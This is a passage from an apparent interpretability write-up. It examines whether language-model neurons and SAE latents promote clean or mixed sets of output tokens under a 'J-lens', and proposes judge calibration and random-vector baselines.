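Someone, or some model, also has to decide whether two words on a list are unrelated, and descriptions of inputs have the same difficulty. Cammarata notes that his percentages depend on choices such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Tigges and colleagues add that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one understands the computation. Looking at outputs makes the judgment easier in cases like "John", where the words are identical, but whether "Denver" and "skiing" are related is as debatable in a list of outputs as in a set of passages.

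A lenient judge would make mixed outputs look rarer than they are. If the judge calls half of all unrelated pairs related, an observed rate of 1% means a real rate of 2%. If it does so for nine out of ten, the real rate is 10%. So the conclusion that mixed outputs are uncommon holds if the judge is fairly lenient, but not if it is extremely lenient. One could measure this error rate by combining the top words of two randomly chosen neurons and checking how often the judge calls them related.

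Comparing the neurons with random directions would be useful. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, many of which are near-duplicates, such as "John" with and without a space before it. Near-duplicates probably have similar directions in the lens, so if one ranks first for a random vector, its variants are likely to rank close behind. Even a meaningless vector could then appear to promote one concept. If random vectors appeared to promote a mix of concepts much more often than neurons do, that would show the neurons' clean outputs aren't just a product of the lens.

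### Latents have output vectors too

The J-lens works the same way on a latent's decoder direction, so the method doesn't favor neurons. The low rate of mixed outputs among neurons would be an argument for neurons over latents only if latents had a higher rate.

Bricken and colleagues came closest to such a comparison in their study of a one-layer model. Claude read descriptions of each unit's inputs and had to identify the tokens the unit promotes, and it did this better for latents than for neurons. A neuron like the one for "John" would fail this test however clear its output, because its inputs give little hint of that output. The test measured how well a unit's inputs match its output, and latents may have done better only because theirs match more closely.

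One reason to expect latents to do well on an output test is that an SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer can combine several neurons into one direction. It could merge A and B from the example above into a clean unit for "John". The transcoder latents for "red" in Gemma 3 4B may be a real example. But later layers may hardly use some latents' directions, and the word lists for those latents might be meaningless.

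The causal evidence so far favors neither neurons nor latents. Arora and colleagues needed about as many neurons as latents to reproduce a model's choice of verb. They report that their findings also held when they looked for circuits without pairing each sentence with its singular or plural counterpart. To compare how readable the outputs are, one would take random neurons and latents from the same MLP layer, match them for how strongly they affect the output, and have a judge who doesn't know which is which read their J-lens lists.
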